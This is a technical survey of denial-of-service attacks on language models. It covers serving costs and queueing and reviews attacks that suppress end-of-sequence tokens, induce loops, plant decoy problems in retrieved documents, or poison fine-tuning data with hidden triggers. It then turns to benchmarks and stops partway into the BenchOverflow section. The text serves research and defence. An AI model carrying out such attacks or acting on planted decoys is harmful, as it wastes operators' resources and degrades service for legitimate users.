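# Evaluating denial-of-service attacks on language models: token amplification, resource exhaustion and the lack of a standard benchmark

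## How can one request exhaust a language model service?

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is an attempt to make a service slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, face an unusual form of this attack because the work a request causes depends largely on how much text the model writes in reply. The operator does not know that length when the request arrives. A short question can lead to a one-word answer or to tens of thousands of words. Someone who can steer a model towards very long answers can therefore load the servers heavily while sending little traffic. Researchers use many names for these attacks, and the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats sponge, slowdown, energy-latency and resource-consumption attacks as one family.

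### The generation loop

A language model processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To answer a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and everything written so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. According to *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the serving program vLLM, this loop stops when the model emits an end-of-sequence (EOS) token or the text reaches a maximum length. Operators and users can set that maximum as an output cap, the largest number of tokens the model may generate for one request. The context window is a wider limit that covers input and output together and depends on the model's design.

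These limits are now high. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro accepts up to 1 million input tokens and writes up to 65,000. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they run the same loop for every token of those steps. According to *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the sender directly controls only the prompt, whose length the provider can restrict, but can indirectly influence a much longer stretch of reasoning.

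### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

A server handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The server has all the prompt tokens from the start, so the accelerator (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) can work on them in parallel, and for long prompts its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *DistServe* that one 512-token prompt comes close to saturating an NVIDIA A100 running a 13-billion-parameter model.

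The decode phase generates the rest of the answer, one token per step. Each step needs the previous token, so the steps of one answer cannot run in parallel. The accelerator must also read the model's weights from memory at every step. With a single request, each read produces only one token, so speed is limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that at one token every 100 milliseconds, the arithmetic units are idle for over 90% of each step.

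To relate a new token to the text before it, the model also needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. Recomputing them every time would be wasteful, so the server keeps them in accelerator memory. This store is the KV cache. It holds the intermediate results for every token of the requests in progress, and it grows with every token that the model reads or writes. For a standard design its size is easy to calculate:

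KV memory per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel units within a layer that compare tokens with one another, and the head dimension is the length of the lists they use. Raschka explains in *kv cache calculations* that the formula counts only the KV heads because many models let several heads share one stored key and value.

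In a model with 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value, each token occupies 147,456 bytes of KV cache. A request with 32,768 tokens of prompt and answer therefore holds about 4.8 GB by the time it ends. If the model has 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each and runs on a 48 GB card, with the server limited to 90% of the card's memory, the weights take 16 GB and leave about 27 GB, ignoring working memory. That is enough for more than 180 requests of 1,000 tokens, or for five of 32,768 tokens.

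Older models stored more data per token, though they had much shorter context limits. OPT-13B, Kwon and colleagues' example, needs 800 KB per token, but its 2,048-token limit caps a request at 1.6 GB. Raschka's *kv cache long context bottleneck* describes other ways that newer designs shrink the cache, including lower precision, compression and sliding windows that drop old tokens. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many tokens it takes to fill a server's memory.

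The memory a request takes up also depends on the serving program. Earlier programs reserved memory for a request's maximum length as soon as it arrived, so short and long answers under the same cap took up the same amount. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in such systems held token data. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, so a short answer takes up less memory than a long one.

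### Sharing one machine

Servers reduce the idle time of the arithmetic units by processing many requests in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. With a fixed batch, every request would have to wait for the longest answer to finish. Current systems use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after each generation step and waiting ones join. A new request can then start after one step if there is enough free memory for its KV cache. A very long answer to another request can still delay it, depending on how full that memory is and what the scheduler does when it runs out.

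Operators judge a language model service partly by the time to first token (TTFT), the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Definitions vary slightly. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) includes the delay before the server schedules the request, whereas Zhong and colleagues first equate TTFT with the prefill phase and add queueing later, in their formulas. Queueing matters most for a DoS study, because a TTFT that excludes it could miss the attack entirely.

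Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time between successive tokens after the first. Typical targets for chat are a TTFT of 0.5 to 2 seconds and a TPOT of 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving*. The total wait is roughly TTFT plus TPOT times the number of tokens. A server that meets both targets, with a TTFT of 1 second and a TPOT of 50 milliseconds, takes 11 seconds to produce a 200-token answer and almost 27 minutes to produce a 32,000-token answer.

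Throughput counts the tokens generated per second across all requests. Goodput counts the useful requests completed successfully per unit of time, where success usually means meeting latency targets. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) counts only completed requests that meet one target for the time to the first token and another for the gaps between tokens. Zhong and colleagues define goodput as the highest request rate per GPU at which a set share of requests, say 90%, meets both targets. By that measure, their 13-billion-parameter model reached about 1.6 requests per second on one A100. During an attack, throughput can stay high while goodput falls, because every token of an attacker's endless answer adds to throughput even though legitimate users may be getting less service.

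### What one answer costs

The processing time of an answer, leaving out the queue, is a sum over its steps:

time = prefill(L) + s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)

L is the length of the prompt, N the number of decode steps and s(t) the duration of step t. Wang and colleagues approximate the duration of a step as

s(t) ≈ b + a × F(t) / W

where F(t) is the number of tokens in the KV cache across all running requests, a is the KV memory per token, W is the memory bandwidth and b collects whatever does not depend on the amount of text. For a request that runs alone, F(t) is simply L + t. Adding up the steps gives

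decode time ≈ N × b + (a / W) × (N × L + N × (N + 1) / 2)

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the answer. The last grows with its square, because each new token is computed from a longer text. How much the last term adds depends on the machine. At a bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second, fetching the weights of the model in the example above takes 16 milliseconds per step. For an answer of 32,768 tokens to a very short prompt, fetching the weights then takes about 524 seconds, and reading the growing cache adds another 79 seconds, or 15%.

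A rough estimate can assume a fixed amount of work per token, as *ReasoningBomb* does as a first approximation. *ThinkTrap* (2025) likewise treats the work of writing an answer as roughly linear in its length. The approximation gets worse as more long requests run at once, because F(t) includes every request's tokens. With five requests near the 32,768-token mark, reading the cache takes about 24 milliseconds per step, longer than fetching the weights.

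### More requests, or more work per request

Classical DoS attacks use up bandwidth or connections by sending very many requests or very large ones, and operators respond with rate limits and filters. The attacks covered here increase the work done per request. Gu and colleagues compare them to older attacks on hash tables and regular expressions, in which an input of ordinary size makes a program take its slowest path. Such a request can pass a filter that checks only the number and size of requests.

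A queueing formula that Zhong and colleagues use for prefill shows how the approaches relate. If requests arrive at random at an average rate R and the server spends a fixed time D on each, one after another, then

mean TTFT = D + R × D² / (2 × (1 − R × D))

The wait grows sharply as R × D, the share of time the server is busy, approaches 1. An attacker can raise R by flooding the server with requests, or raise D by sending requests that take longer to process. With D at 0.1 seconds and five requests per second, the mean TTFT is 0.15 seconds. Raising the rate to nine per second increases it to 0.55 seconds. Keeping the rate at five and raising D to 0.18 seconds makes the server equally busy, but the mean TTFT rises to 0.99 seconds, and a rate limit that would catch the flood would miss this attack. The formula assumes that all requests take the same time to process and that the server does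 not batch them, so it can't be used to predict how a few long answers affect a server with continuous batching.

### Three kinds of harm

Extra work can delay the requester's answer, slow the service for other people, or run up a large bill. These effects do not have to occur together. An attacker who provokes a 27-minute answer on a half-empty server mostly wastes their own time. The attack denies service only if benign users wait longer or get errors. A bill can grow while the service runs normally for everybody, so researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack whose harm is the victim's bill.

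*Chatter Attack* (2026) describes how each harm might come about. A malicious user or a competitor can send the requests directly, which raises the provider's computing costs and may delay other users. An ordinary customer can also end up paying for output that an attacker provoked, if the customer's request draws in a document or code repository that the attacker has tampered with, or passes through a dishonest reseller that alters it.

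Ordinary use can also overload a service. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, cite the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its reasoning would need exhausted the available capacity and disrupted the service. An experiment that records only the length or duration of the attacked answer can show the requester's delay and, if the price is known, the bill, but not the effect on other users. Gu and colleagues find that most primary studies take measurements at the model rather than in the surrounding system.

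### From sponge examples to NMTSloth

Before today's chatbots, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that use as much time and energy as possible while staying the same size as normal ones. They searched both with access to the model's internals (white-box) and with access only to its inputs and outputs (black-box). In text models, the extra work came mainly from unfamiliar strings, which break up into more tokens, and from longer outputs. The effect varied widely by task. For one English-to-German translation model, energy use rose about 31-fold and running time about 26-fold. For judging whether a sentence is grammatical, energy use roughly doubled at most. Image models, which do nearly the same work for every picture, used 1% to 3% more energy.

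In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service for a 50-character input from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Much of that factor comes from the very small baseline, and they suspected that Azure was caching inputs it had seen before, which would distort the timings. They also sent one request at a time, so they measured the delay for the requester but not the effect on other users. Even on their own hardware, time and energy sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similarly configured servers. They argued that limiting the number of requests is not enough, and proposed that operators measure the time and energy normal inputs use and cut off any request that uses far more. Among more recent extensions, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) applies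 the idea to networks for battery-powered sensors.

In 2022 Chen, Song and colleagues, in *NMTSloth*, aimed at the EOS token itself. Using white-box access to machine-translation systems, they looked for edits of one to three tokens that make the EOS token less likely at each step, so that the translation runs on towards the cap. In one case a single added character raised the response time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. Across three systems, edits of one character or token raised latency by 85% to 3,153% on an ordinary processor and by 76% to 1,953% on a GPU. (An increase of 3,153% means about 32 times the original time; the literature mixes percentages and factors freely.)

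*NMTSloth* also found that loose output limits left attackers plenty of room. Of 1,400 public translation systems whose configuration set a maximum length, 97.86% allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than most translations need, and none set a time limit. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022), whose team includes two of the NMTSloth researchers, extended the method to general language models and to black-box access. Later attacks on output length aim for much longer answers. Among the ten most downloaded models listed in *LLMEffiChecker*, the configured maximum ranges from 50 tokens for GPT-2 to 4,096 for StableBeluga-7B, so an attack that suppressed the EOS token perfectly in both would produce about 80 times as much text from StableBeluga-7B as from GPT-2.

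## How do attackers make a model write more?

The translation attacks of 2022 made the EOS token unlikely, so the model kept writing towards the length cap. Some attacks on chatbots still work this way. Others leave the stopping behaviour alone and give the model a task that takes many tokens to finish. Zhang and colleagues base their survey's taxonomy on this difference. In overthinking, the answer stays on the task and would end by itself, but it is far longer than it needs to be. In unbounded drift, the text no longer follows the task, or the model no longer stops normally, and the answer typically falls into a loop. The distinction does not depend on length alone, so a 20,000-token discussion of a simple sum is still overthinking and a phrase repeated for 1,000 tokens is drift. If one turns into the other, they classify the case by the mechanism that mainly prolongs the text.

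### Suppressing the end of the answer

An attacker who has a model's weights can optimise the prompt. The weights let the attacker estimate how swapping one token of the prompt would change the probability of any token in the answer. The attacker makes a useful swap and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. The resulting prompts tend to look like gibberish.

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) lengthened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They found that making the answer open with a short greeting repeated many times was more effective than targeting the EOS token. The repetition broke the model out of its usual chat format, and the gibberish that followed did not end. Without the attack, 50 answers averaged 128 tokens and the longest had 178. With it, the average rose to 6,019 tokens, about 47 times as many.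 This result comes from one prompt and a model released in 2023, with no strict output cap. Under a cap of 1,024 tokens, the same attack could have lengthened the average answer eightfold at most. Geiping and colleagues say that a stricter limit would have been better practice.

*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Engorgio, a method that directly targets the probability of the EOS token. Because nobody can predict where a model would otherwise stop, Engorgio searches for a prompt that makes the sum of the EOS probabilities at all positions small. A second term in the search favours text the model itself is likely to write, which ties the prompt more closely to the long continuation.

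The Engorgio paper tested its attack with white-box access on 13 open models, mostly with answers capped at 1,024 tokens, and compared it with ordinary prompts, plain requests for a long answer and two older attacks. On LLaMA-30B with a cap of 2,048, the average answer length rose from 622 tokens for ordinary prompts to 2,019 with Engorgio, and the share of answers that reached the cap rose from 12% to 95%.

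LLaMA-30B is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Models fine-tuned for chat, meaning trained further on example conversations, were less predictable. Their results depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of answers that reached the cap fell from 98% to 33% on the chat model StableLM and from 90% to 24% on another, Samantha. The main results for both models use a temperature of 0.1.

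### Starting a loop

Once a phrase has appeared several times in a text, a model is often most likely to repeat it, and each repetition makes the next more likely. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked this with entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens. In chat models, a few repetitions in the answer itself quickly lowered the answer's entropy, but repetition in the prompt alone did not. Their attack therefore adds a suffix to an ordinary question, optimised to make the model copy a repeating pattern into its answer.

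When the attacker had white-box access to Llama 2 13B and answers were capped at 8,192 tokens, the average answer grew from 298 to 7,439 tokens, and 91% of the prompts succeeded. Across twelve open models, the white-box attack's success rate ranged from 46% to 100%. Li and colleagues ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if more than 12.5% of the runs (at least three) reached the cap. This lenient rule probably did little to inflate the success rates, because most of the average lengths are close to what one would expect if successful prompts reached the cap nearly every time.

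Loops of a single token are easy to catch. When Li and colleagues added a filter that stops generation after too many identical tokens in a row, the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 93% to 14%. The success rate of a variant that repeats a five-token phrase fell only from 79% to 76%.

Li and colleagues also reran Engorgio and LLMEffiChecker, one of the older attacks in Dong and colleagues' comparison, and got the opposite ranking. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, Dong and colleagues had found that 60% of the answers to Engorgio's prompts reached a cap of 1,024 tokens, while none of the answers to LLMEffiChecker's did. Li and colleagues used a cap of 2,048 tokens and measured 1% for Engorgio and 22% for LLMEffiChecker.

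They suspect that the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's text from the model's answer, is responsible. Without a template, Engorgio did reach the cap for 74% of prompts on one model and 82% on another, but ordinary prompts also reached it 26% and 54% of the time. The template can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues also used templates for chat models. The two studies also used different caps and success rules, and they tested LLMEffiChecker differently. Dong and colleagues averaged the results of three variants, while Li and colleagues chose the strongest variant.

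The weights of commercial models are secret, but an attacker can prepare a prompt on open models and hope that it transfers. Li and colleagues optimised prompts on two Llama 3 models, then tested them on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses reached a 2,048-token cap in 43% and 37% of cases respectively, and averaged 927 and 894 tokens, or 2.7 and 2 times the length of responses to ordinary prompts. The effect was much smaller than on the Llama models. *ThinkTrap* likewise found that prompts made for one model were largely ineffective on newer, unrelated ones.

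### Requests that take a long time to answer

An attacker with only black-box access can ask for something that needs a long answer. *Crabs* (2024) automates this with AutoDoS, a method that expands a question into a tree of sub-questions, so that a complete answer has to cover every branch. Because the text stays on the subject, Zhang and colleagues count the attack as overthinking. The tests compared AutoDoS with ordinary queries and earlier attack prompts, using caps of 16,384 tokens for GPT models, 8,192 for most others and 2,048 for Gemma.

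The best-known result in *Crabs* is a more than 250-fold increase in response latency. Longer answers alone are unlikely to explain it, because an answer capped at 8,192 tokens can be 250 times as long as a benign one only if the benign one has 32 tokens or fewer. The increase probably also includes time that requests spent waiting on a busy server.

More recent work suggests that attackers often don't need elaborate prompts. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *BenchOverflow* (2026) both used plain-language requests to produce excessively long answers.

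### Longer hidden reasoning

Reasoning models can overthink even when no one is attacking them. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which models tended to reason in circles instead of declining to answer when a question lacked a necessary premise. Several attacks exploit this tendency. The extra tokens are hard for users to notice because many providers show only the answer.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, consider an attacker who never prompts the victim's model directly. The attacker plants an unrelated decoy problem in a web page or document that an application will later retrieve. If the attack works, when a user asks an ordinary question about the page, the model also works through the decoy, then answers the question correctly without mentioning the decoy. The user notices little except perhaps a delay, and the application's operator pays for the extra reasoning.

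Problems that people find easier sometimes made better decoys. Averaged over three reasoning models, a Sudoku drew 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad drew 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps lead to longer reasoning because they give a model more chances to check its work and backtrack. They also used a language model to write variants of the decoys and kept those that drew the longest reasoning.

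The attack increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from about 920 to 13,500 tokens, or 14.6-fold, on factual questions from the FreshQA dataset, and every answer stayed correct. The largest increase was 46-fold, on the SQuAD question set. In the revised version of the paper, the attack also made OpenAI's GPT-5 use up to 27.7 times its baseline of 560 reasoning tokens.

In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried OverThink on other tasks and got very different results. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, o3 wrote 757 tokens without the attack and 787 with it, while the smaller o3-mini's output rose from 822 to 9,096. On a harder programming set, two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, wrote about two to three times as much under attack, but their share of correct solutions fell from around 65% to 15%, which makes the attack easy to notice. On competition mathematics,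 Qwen3-32B wrote less with the attack than without it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the strongest model skips a decoy unrelated to the question, while weaker models get confused. The GPT-5 result makes it doubtful that stronger models are generally immune. Kumar and colleagues optimised their decoys and worked some into the retrieved text. Zhu and colleagues instead used a fixed template on programming and mathematics problems, which do not depend on a retrieved document.

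Zhu and colleagues' own attack replaces some of the characters in a question with numerical codes, which the model has to decode before it can understand the task. The attacker needs only black-box access. On HumanEval, o3's output rose from 757 to 1,928 tokens, about 2.5-fold, and accuracy stayed at 98%. On the harder programming set, QwQ-32B's output rose from 4,181 to 8,532 tokens and its accuracy fell by four percentage points. This increase is smaller than OverThink's on the same model, but the answers remain usable.

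*ReasoningBomb* searches for complete prompts that read naturally and lead to very long reasoning. It sets three requirements for a practical attack: the reasoning must be long relative to the prompt, the text must not stand out to a detector, and the search must not slow down as it finds better prompts. A search that waited for the full answer to every candidate would slow down, because better prompts take longer to answer.

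The first requirement defines amplification as output length divided by input length, which is a poor measure of how unusually long an answer is. A 50-token puzzle that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has a ratio of 200, but if an ordinary puzzle of the same length takes 5,000, the attack has only doubled the output.

Kumar and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on o1 as a baseline and found hardly any effect. Reasoning rose from about 920 to 1,100 tokens, and 20% of the answers became wrong. This is weak evidence about how well ReasoningBomb works when an attacker sends its prompts directly, because they ran it on FreshQA questions. That setting suits planted decoys better than an attack whose author normally controls the whole prompt.

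### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also affects how long a model's answers are. Dong and colleagues point out that some chat models learned from examples cut off at a fixed length, such as 512 tokens for Alpaca, which may bias them towards short answers. An attacker who can add training examples can make the answers longer instead. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), which calls its method P-DoS, found that one poisoned example was enough and that the fine-tuning cost less than $1. After poisoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeated themselves up to their maximum of about 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before.

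An attacker who contributes training data can make a plain-language instruction set off the long answer, even if its wording varies. An attacker who publishes a whole model has more control and can build in a secret trigger instead. Both need access to the training process, which none of the prompt-based attacks require. P-DoS compares a poisoned model with the same model before poisoning, while the other studies compare an attack prompt with a benign one. The GPT-4o figures are for a model and fine-tuning service from 2024, and do not show whether current services would accept such a poisoned example.

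### Images

Attackers can also target models that accept pictures, since a picture can change slightly without looking different to a person. Verbose Images, which Gao, Bai and colleagues published in 2024, alters the pixels so that a model describing the picture is less likely to end its description. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) used it as a baseline on the model InstructBLIP with 200 photographs. The average description grew 3.9-fold, from 86 to 332 tokens, while random noise in the picture made no difference. Response time rose only 3.6-fold and energy use 2.9-fold, so even within one experiment the amplification factor depends on which quantity is measured. *LingoLoop Attack* builds on the finding that the chance of an EOS token depends strongly on parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. It also pushes the model towards repetitive sentences. Zhang and colleagues class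 this attack as drift.

### Why the results are not on one scale

For an attack that causes drift, the cap largely determines the average length. If a share h of the answers reaches a cap of C tokens and the rest average m tokens, then

average length = h × C + (1 − h) × m

Dong and colleagues' results for Samantha show how much the output cap affects the measured amplification. (Their averages include the prompt's 32 tokens.) With a cap of 1,024 tokens, 89% of the answers reached the cap and the average was 944 tokens, 4.1 times the average for ordinary prompts. With a cap of 4,096, 95% reached it and the average was 3,952 tokens, or 12.6 times. The factor tripled although the attack was only slightly more reliable in the second test. Capped answers account for more than 96% of both averages. Nobody knows how long those answers would have been without the cap, so the share that reached it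 is more informative than the mean length.

A high share of answers reaching the token cap can also mislead if ordinary prompts often produce long answers. On LLaMA-2-7B, a base model, every answer to an Engorgio prompt reached the 1,024-token cap, but so did 69% of answers to ordinary prompts. The Engorgio prompts increased the average answer length by only a quarter.

An overthinking model usually stops by itself, so the amplification factor depends less on the output cap and more on the benign task. Zhu and colleagues' headline factor of 2.5 for o3 comes from HumanEval, where the attack added 1,171 tokens to a short answer. On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the attack added 3,634 tokens, but the factor was only 1.5 because o3 already wrote 7,407 tokens without it. Despite the lower factor, the provider had to generate about three times as much extra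 output on the mathematics problems as on HumanEval.

Attacks are also hard to compare because researchers disagree about whether the model's answers must be correct. OverThink drew 12,511 tokens from QwQ-32B on the harder programming set, but most of the solutions were wrong. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure, though it would be a strong result by Dong and colleagues' measures, which ignore what the text says. Accuracy would matter to an attacker who plants text in somebody else's document, because wrong answers invite a closer look, but not to one who pays for the requests and throws the answers away.

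The retests add some independent evidence, but teams with a competing method ran all of them and had less reason than the original researchers to make the older attack perform as well as possible. The table lists what each study counted as success, the cap it used and one of its results.

| Attack | What counted as success | Output cap in tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Longer average answer | No strict cap | 128 → 6,019 tokens (Llama 2 7B chat) |
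| Engorgio, Dong and colleagues | Average length and share of answers reaching the cap | 1,024; up to 4,096 in some tests | 314 → 3,952 tokens (Samantha) |
| LoopLLM, Li and colleagues | At least 3 of 16 runs reach the cap | 1,024 to 8,192 | 298 → 7,439 tokens (Llama 2 13B) |
| AutoDoS, *Crabs* | Longer output and latency than ordinary queries | 2,048 to 16,384 | Latency up more than 250-fold |
| OverThink, Kumar and colleagues | More reasoning, with a correct answer and no trace of the decoy | Each provider's own limit | 920 → 13,500 reasoning tokens (o1) |
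| ExtendAttack, Zhu and colleagues | Longer output at similar accuracy | Provider's default; 40,960 for prompt and answer together on open models | 757 → 1,928 tokens (o3) |
| *ReasoningBomb* | Long reasoning relative to the prompt, in natural-looking text | o1's own limit in the retest | 920 → 1,100 reasoning tokens (o1, Kumar and colleagues' retest) |
| P-DoS, *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* | Answers up to the maximum length after poisoning | About 16,000 | 500 → 16,000 tokens (GPT-4o) |

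## What do existing benchmarks measure?

A benchmark can remove some of these differences by fixing the models, the output cap and the score, but the best-known benchmarks for attacks on language models do not cover denial of service. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) audited six of them, including HarmBench, which tests whether attacks can make a model give harmful answers, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model that uses tools. None of the six tested for service disruption, although the researchers found 103 distinct attacks of that kind in the literature.

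A few specialised test sets fill part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues name two in their March 2026 survey, and other researchers have since added more. Some compare attack methods on the same models, others compare models on the same prompts, and the most recent estimate how often a model produces excessively long output on prompts that weren't chosen to cause it.

### EOGen and RL-GOAL

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing attackers. The attackers have black-box access to the model and know how it splits text into tokens. The benchmark includes two automated attackers. EOGen starts with very short prompts made of English-looking words, keeps the ones that produce the longest answers, and recombines and alters them over many rounds. A full search takes about 10,000 queries. RL-GOAL is a small neural network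 that writes a prefix for the prompt and learns by trial and error which prefixes lead to long answers. Manu and colleagues trained it against Llama 2 7B and then tested it on other models.

Their main score is the Over-Generation Factor (OGF):

OGF = L / C

OGF is L/C, where L is the number of tokens the model generates and C is its context window. Success@≥k is the share of runs with an OGF of at least k, so Success@≥2 is the share of answers at least twice as long as the window. The stall rate is the share of runs that reach the output cap without an EOS token. For most of the models, the cap is four times the window, so the OGF cannot exceed 4 and the stall rate is practically the same as Success@≥4.

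The table compares RL-GOAL with the same starting text without a prefix, over 1,000 runs per model with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The amplification factor is the ratio of the two mean lengths.

| Model | Context window | Mean tokens | Amplification factor | Mean OGF | Success@≥1 | Stall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,477 → 8,342 | 5.6 | 0.36 → 2.04 | 12.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 28.7% |
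| Llama 2 13B chat | 4,096 | 369 → 2,055 | 5.6 | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0.5% → 35.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 4,096 | 2,687 → 11,061 | 4.1 | 0.66 → 2.70 | 16.4% → 79.4% | 2.3% → 46.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2,048 | 1,671 → 3,113 | 1.9 | 0.82 → 1.52 | 20.8% → 72.9% | 1.8% → 0.3% |

Phi-3 has the highest OGF, 2.70, and 46% of its runs hit the cap. Those runs contribute 1.84 of the 2.70, so a higher cap would probably have produced a higher score.

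Manu and colleagues call Llama 2 13B chat comparatively robust. Its OGF is low because its normal answers are much shorter than those of Llama 2 7B, but the attack multiplied the length of both models' answers by 5.6. "Robust" is still a fair description for an operator worried about capacity, because the attack added about 1,700 tokens per answer for the chat model and 6,900 for Llama 2 7B.

The benchmark also records how long each answer takes. For Llama 2 7B, the mean time rose 7.3-fold, from 40 to 289 seconds, which is more than the increase in answer length. But Manu and colleagues plot the slowdown relative to the median time without a prefix, which is only 12 seconds. By that measure, the average attacked run took 24 times as long.

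### Random prompts as a baseline

Manu and colleagues conclude that EOGen beats all the baselines on all three models they tested. Their figures clearly support this only for Phi-3, where 52.1% of the answers to EOGen's prompts filled the context window, compared with 33.3% for a plain request never to stop and 13.9% for a few random words. On Llama 2 7B, EOGen leads random words by only 17.4% to 14.0%, and the lead disappears at the higher thresholds. On DeepSeek-Coder, random words did slightly better than EOGen, with a mean OGF of 0.50 against 0.49 and a Success@≥1 of 16.3% against 13.3%. EOGen led only on Success@≥2, by 7.7% to 5.8%.

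The search on DeepSeek-Coder was shorter than the others because computing time was limited, which may have weakened EOGen's results. A more general reason is that DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 2 7B are base models, and a few unconnected words give them no obvious place to stop. Phi-3 was trained to answer questions, but it received EOGen's prompts without the chat template. Li and colleagues found that a template can eliminate most of Engorgio's effect, so the Phi-3 result may not apply to a chat service, where users cannot remove the template.

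EOGen's prompts had a more consistent effect when Manu and colleagues appended them to ordinary instructions. The share of answers that filled the window rose from 4.7% to 25.4% on Llama 2 7B and from 5.4% to 23.7% on DeepSeek-Coder. Manu and colleagues did not append random words to the same instructions, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to EOGen's search.

They also argue that the search works better when it is restricted to English-looking words. In their test on Llama 2 7B, a shorter, unrestricted search filled the window more often (29.3% against 17.4%) but reached twice the window less often (2.8% against 4.5%).

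The case for RL-GOAL is stronger. Manu and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that picks tokens at random, again on Llama 2 7B. Answers filled the window in 12.8% of runs without a prefix, 64.2% with random prefixes and 88.2% with the trained network. Most of the gain at that threshold therefore comes from adding text of any kind. But answers twice as long as the window occurred in 36.0% of runs with the trained network, compared with 3.4% with random prefixes and 3.1% without a prefix.

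### What the OGF depends on

Dividing by the context window does not make results from different models comparable, because the resources used to generate an answer do not depend on the size of the window. The 8,342 tokens that RL-GOAL drew from Llama 2 7B score 2.04 because the window is 4,096 tokens. With a window of 131,072 tokens, the same answer would score 0.064. To reach an OGF of 1 with that window, Llama 2 7B would need to generate text for about 75 minutes at the speed Manu and colleagues measured. The problem also arises within the benchmark, where Pythia's average of 3,113 tokens scores 1.52, while the 3,708 tokens that random prefixes drew from Llama 2 7B score only 0.91.

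An OGF above 1 also requires software that keeps generating after the window is full. Manu and colleagues used the generate function of Hugging Face, a widely used library for running models, and set the cap well above the window. A server that stops when the prompt and answer together fill the window would end every run at an OGF just below 1. Kwon and colleagues assume such a limit when they calculate the memory one request can use in vLLM, though nobody appears to have checked how widely servers enforce it.

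On a server with that limit, Success@≥2 and Success@≥4 would be zero for every attack. Success@≥1 would still be useful because it is roughly the share of answers that the limit would cut off. RL-GOAL would still be far ahead of the runs without a prefix, at 88% to 13%, but its lead over random prefixes would be 88% to 64% instead of 36% to 3%. A model generating text beyond its context window is also working outside the range it was designed for, so the prompt may not be the only reason it fails to stop.

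Manu and colleagues note that they tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and context windows shorter than 32,000 tokens. They add that real services have rate limits and filters, and that their prompts may be unnatural enough to detect. They also withheld the prompts most useful to an attacker. This is a sensible precaution, but other researchers have to repeat the search and will end up with different prompts.

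### BenchOverflow

Ordinary requests once looked like a weak form of attack. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, which introduced P-DoS, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried 125 plain-language instructions on seven models and found that the average answer length stayed within 2,000 tokens. They turned to poisoned training data instead.

*BenchOverflow*, by researchers at the security company DeepKeep, uses ordinary requests to compare models. It contains more than 300 prompts for each of nine strategies. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from a template with good and bad examples. The researchers ran 100 prompts per strategy four times each on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The output cap was 5,000 tokens throughout. For comparison, each model also answered 100 ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant, a public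 collection of chatbot conversations.

The main score is the cap-saturation rate, the share of answers that reach 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answers were refusals. The table lists the strategies and the refusal rates for three of the nine models.

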